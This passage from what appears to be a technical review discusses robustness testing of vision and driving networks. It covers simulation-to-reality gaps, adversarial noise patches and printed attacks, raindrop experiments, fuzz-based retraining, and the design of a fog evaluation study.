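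For real roads, the tester has to find out how common each condition is. Huang and colleagues define a network's overall robustness as a sum over groups of similar pictures, with each group weighted by its probability. They estimate the probabilities from the existing dataset, so if it contains no fog, fog gets almost no weight. Weather records would be a better source for the probability of fog.

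Suppose a network fails on 40% of pictures in dense fog and on 1% of all others. In a city where dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving time, the overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0%. If dense fog makes up 3% of driving time, the rate is about 2.2%. The 40% must be measured on fog settings sampled at random, in proportion to how often they occur, because a search concentrates on the settings where the network does worst.

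## Whether the failures occur with real cameras and whether retraining removes them

A tester can learn from weather records how often dense fog occurs, but not whether a network that fails in generated fog also fails in real fog. The tester can check this in two ways. In a *reproduction test*, the tester creates the same conditions in front of a real camera and sees whether the network fails again. In a *retraining test*, the tester trains the network on the generated images and measures whether it gets better at real pictures taken in bad conditions. Most of the search studies described so far ran neither test.

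A reproduction test may also be only partly real. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the *perception gap*, where simulated sensors differ from real ones, from the *actuation gap*, where the simulated vehicle moves differently from a real one. A test is partly real if, for example, it uses a robot with real motors and a real camera but adds noise to the camera images in software.

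### Noise patches on a rover

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, looked for patches of noise that make a small rover leave its track. The rover's network turns each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed. Noise tuned to a single image may stop working as soon as the rover moves, so the team searched for patches that work on many images:

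1. Group 16,048 driving images by their appearance and the rover's movement, and take one image from each group. This left 51.
2. Estimate how strongly each pixel affects the steering, using the network's gradients, and add up the results for the 51 images to make a map.
3. Pick a candidate from an archive and add, remove, move or resize a round patch. The map makes influential areas more likely to be covered.
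4. Fill the patches with random noise, apply them to all 51 images, and measure the average change in steering and the number of changed pixels.
5. Archive the new candidate if no archived one dominates it, and return to step 3.

Each candidate had at most ten patches and changed less than 10% of the picture. Each run made 1,000 tries and kept up to 20 candidates, which the team then tested in a driving simulator. The table shows the median share of candidates that drove the simulated rover off the track.

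| Search | Success | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
| Archive, one image at a time | 50.0% | 2,920 s |
| Archive, 51 images | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Archive, 51 images and map | **70.0%** | 5,915 s |

Without the map, neither archive version was significantly better than unguided search, so most of the improvement seems to come from the map, which a tester who can see only the network's answers couldn't make. Each method also got the same number of tries rather than the same amount of time. The full method took about 1.6 hours (5,915 seconds) per run on a laptop, and unguided search could have made nearly 1,600 tries in that time.

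### What a precision of 0.95 means

The team then tried 60 candidates on the real rover, half of which had caused a failure in simulation. Each candidate had one real run and two simulated ones, and the team compared the real run with both, which gives 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated rover left the track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated rover stayed on** | 28 | 31 |

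The precision, the share of simulated failures that also occurred in reality, was 58/61 = 0.95. But the real rover left the track with 43 of the 60 candidates, so always predicting failure would have given a precision of 0.72. The 61 comparisons involve only about 30 different candidates, so the true precision could easily be anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99.

The real rover failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where it had passed in simulation, so a simulated pass was weak evidence of a real one. The difference in tracks may explain part of this, since the simulated track was a large oval and the real one had tighter bends. Recall, the share of real failures that the simulation had predicted, was 58/86 = 0.67. This figure depends on the team's choice to test equal numbers of simulated failures and passes. If 70% of the candidates had failed in simulation, as in the median run, the same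 error rates would give a recall of about 0.82.

The precision doesn't show that the failures would occur in ordinary use. No lens, sensor or weather puts round patches of noise in fixed places in a picture. Sohail and colleagues don't explain how the noise got into the real rover's images. If software added it to each frame, as seems likely, the experiment mainly tested whether a real rover reacts to bad steering commands as a simulated one does. The real rover also wasn't tested with randomly placed patches, many of which might have caused failures too on a track with tight bends. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out more generally that stability under perturbations doesn't by itself establish that a test corresponds to reality.

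### A model car and its simulated twin

An older experiment used distortions closer to natural ones. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella drove a 1:16 scale model car around an 11 m track and built a simulated copy of both. They used software to add 19 types of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, to the camera images. Testing each type at five severities on three steering networks gave 285 tests on the real track and another 285 in simulation.

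The simulated and real cars failed in similar numbers of tests (197 and 206), but the real car's failures were more serious. It left the track without recovering in 191 tests, compared with 152 in simulation, and blur accounted for more than half of the difference (57 against 36). Stocco and colleagues also tried an adversarial pattern, the same for every frame, that pushes the car to one side. It caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated tests but only 22 of 36 real ones. They think that the noise and variation in real images make such attacks less effective. But they had trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars, and one of the three pairs of networks accounts for eight of the ten fewer failures in the real tests, so differences between the networks may be part of the cause.

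The real car failed 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. The team measured the network's uncertainty in simulation, much as ORBIT does, and the 42 tests with the highest uncertainty included 21 of the 25 failures. This is the team's most practical result, because a tester with little time on real hardware could use uncertainty to decide which simulated passes to check.

### Printed adversarial examples

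Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether adversarial noise still fools a network after passing through a real camera. They printed clean and attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, held roughly straight in normal indoor light. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. The table shows the accuracy of the network, Inception v3, when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working in the photograph.

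| Attack | Clean, photographed | Attacked, digital | Attacked, photographed | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The crudest attack survived best because printing and photographing disturb exact pixel values, and the attacks with many steps fit their noise closely to those values. In separate digital tests, blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks with many steps, while changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks of any kind.

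Inception v3 is long out of date, but the result still shows that adversarial noise can fool a network through a real camera if someone prints it. Failures therefore can't be divided simply into artificial ones, which exist only inside a computer, and real ones, which a camera can record. Reproducing a failure with a camera shows that it still occurs when the image passes through the camera. The tester must also show that something in ordinary use, such as fog or a drop of water, would cause it.

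### Real drops on glass

Water drops meet this condition, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) used them for both a reproduction test and a retraining test in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*. They sprayed water on a glass plate, held it between a camera and a screen showing a picture, and moved the plate around for five seconds. They counted a failure if the network misread at least one frame of the video. This happened for 54% of pictures of Chinese road signs, 59% of German ones, and 92% of 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels.

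These rates are much higher than the failure rate for a single frame. At 30 frames a second, five seconds of video contain 150 frames. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being misread, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true rate per frame is probably higher, but the study doesn't report it. Photographing a screen can also cause errors by itself, but the study gives no results for a dry plate.

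For retraining, the team needed more pictures of drops than they could take. They trained a GAN on 1,119 pairs of real photographs, one with drops and one without, and rewarded it for generating drops that confused a classifier. By a standard statistical measure, its pictures were almost as close to real ones as two halves of the real collection were to each other. The team then trained each network on an equal mix of clean pictures and pictures with generated drops.

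| Pictures | Clean accuracy | Failures, generated drops | Failures, real drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 76.1% → 73.4% | 64.5% → 29.0% | 92% → 69% |
| Chinese signs | 98.1% → 99.7% | 72.6% → 18.2% | 54% → 27% |
| German signs | 97.5% → 99.0% | 66.6% → 23.5% | 59% → 37% |

Retraining reduced failures with real drops by a quarter to a half, which is good evidence that generated images can help with a real distortion. Failures with generated drops fell by 55–75%, so testing only on those would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on randomly chosen drops. The networks also got better at clean road signs, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the difficult drops.

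### Searching during training

Sensei, a tool from 2020, does compare a search with random choice. Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe its aim as choosing weights w that

minimise the average over all training pictures of max L(f_w(T(x, θ)), y),

where the maximum is over all permitted distortions θ. In other words, the network should do well on the worst version of every picture. Finding the exact worst version each time would take too long, so Sensei spreads a genetic algorithm over the whole training. In each *epoch*, or pass through the training pictures, it makes a few new variants of a picture by crossover and mutation, trains on the one with the highest loss, and keeps the best candidates for the next epoch.

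The variants combine rotation by up to 30°, small shifts, shear, zoom, and changes in brightness and contrast. The researchers compared Sensei with training on one random variant and with training on the worst of ten random variants. They also set Sensei's population to ten. They counted a test picture as correct only if the network got every tested variant of it right. The table shows averages over 15 networks for three edits and 13 networks for six edits.

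| Training pictures | Three edits | Six edits |
|---|---|---|
| Not distorted | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random variant | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten random variants | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | **79.9%** | **66.0%** |

Random variants produced most of the improvement. The genetic algorithm added 4.6 points to worst-of-ten accuracy with three edits and 6.6 with six, which supports the idea that guidance helps more when there are more combinations of edits. Using neuron coverage as the fitness function gave similar accuracy but made training 50% slower.

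Gao and colleagues also tried the more common procedure of searching for failures in a finished network and then retraining it on them. On CIFAR-10 this reached 43.7%, compared with 70.7% for Sensei, which keeps searching for new failures during training because a fixed set becomes outdated as the network changes. However, the retrained networks were trained on the failures for only five more epochs, so the comparison favours Sensei.

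All the tests used the same kinds of edit as the training, and none used photographs taken in real bad conditions. The results therefore show that Sensei solves its own optimisation problem well, but not that the networks it trains would do better on real photographs that are tilted or badly exposed.

### Driver-assistance networks

In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether training on one set of distortions helps with others. They trained SegFormer, a segmentation network, for one more epoch on distorted pictures of a simulated street, then tested it on a different simulated street in several kinds of weather. Its average intersection over union rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in normal weather.

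The result for rain is more interesting because the training distortions included fog and snow filters but no rain, so the network improved in weather it had not been trained on. The study lacks a version of the network trained on clean pictures of the additional street. The additional street may explain the small gain in normal weather, but probably not the much larger gain in rain.

The team also retrained a network that steers a simulated car and controls its speed. After retraining, it completed 78% of the test roads in rain, up from 42%, and 57% in fog, up from 14%. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark overcast sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The network failed on seven roads in that condition before retraining, and the paper's other percentages fit a total of 14 roads.

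All of these gains were measured in simulators, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to real roads. DESIGNATE's retraining gains were measured on real photographs, but the photographs were not chosen for bad weather.

### What retraining can cost

Retraining can make a network worse at ordinary images. Sensei raised accuracy on unaltered images for four of five datasets but lowered it from 92.8% to 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The steering network's measured side-to-side movement in normal weather more than doubled after retraining. Part of that increase may come from difficult roads that only the retrained network completed, since the measure excludes failed drives.

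A small loss on clean pictures can outweigh a large gain in rare conditions. Suppose retraining raises accuracy in dense fog by 20 percentage points and lowers it by 1 point in all other conditions. If dense fog makes up 3% of driving time, the overall change is 0.03 × 20 − 0.97 × 1 ≈ −0.4 points. Dense fog would have to make up at least 4.8% of driving time for the network to gain on average. A manufacturer may still accept the overall loss if errors in fog are more dangerous, but it needs to know both accuracy changes to decide.

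Making a network robust to one kind of distortion may also not protect it from another. Generated raindrops fooled three networks hardened against adversarial noise 52–63% of the time, compared with 19–29% for the strongest pixel attack tested. The two tests weren't equally hard, because the drops could change pixels by more than the attack's limit of 16 steps, but the hardening still offered little protection from drops. Training on gradient attacks likewise hardly helped against SegRMT's specks and stripes.

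### An experiment that would show a benefit

A convincing experiment would test the network on real photographs taken under measured conditions. For fog, a team could set up cameras beside weather stations that record visibility, and photograph the same streets in clear and foggy weather. The team would use the clear pictures to label signs, buildings and other fixed objects, including those hidden by fog in the other pictures. It would also record the exposure time and light level for each picture, and would not use the test streets or days in training or in the search.

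The team would then train several versions of the same network, each with the same number of added pictures and training steps:

- clean pictures only
- fog settings drawn at random within the physical limits
- fog settings chosen by the search within the same limits
- pictures from a gradient attack

The clean version shows the effect of additional training alone, and the random version shows whether the search adds anything to the fog model. The team should repeat the training several times, because two identically trained networks can differ by a point or more. It should report accuracy separately for each band of visibility, for clear weather, and for a distortion that no version trained on, such as real drops on the lens.

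The test set would have to be fairly large. If one version is right on 70% of foggy pictures and another on 75%, a team needs about 1,250 independent pictures for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same pictures reduces this number, but pictures from the same foggy morning resemble each other, so the team would need more of them.

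The same photographs could be used to test whether the failures occur with real cameras. If the search finds that a detector misses signs when visibility is below 80 m and the exposure is longer than 20 ms, the error rate on real photographs should be clearly higher under those conditions than at 120 m or with a shorter exposure. If the detector fails only in the generated fog, the fog model is probably flawed, and retraining on its images would adapt the network to that flaw.
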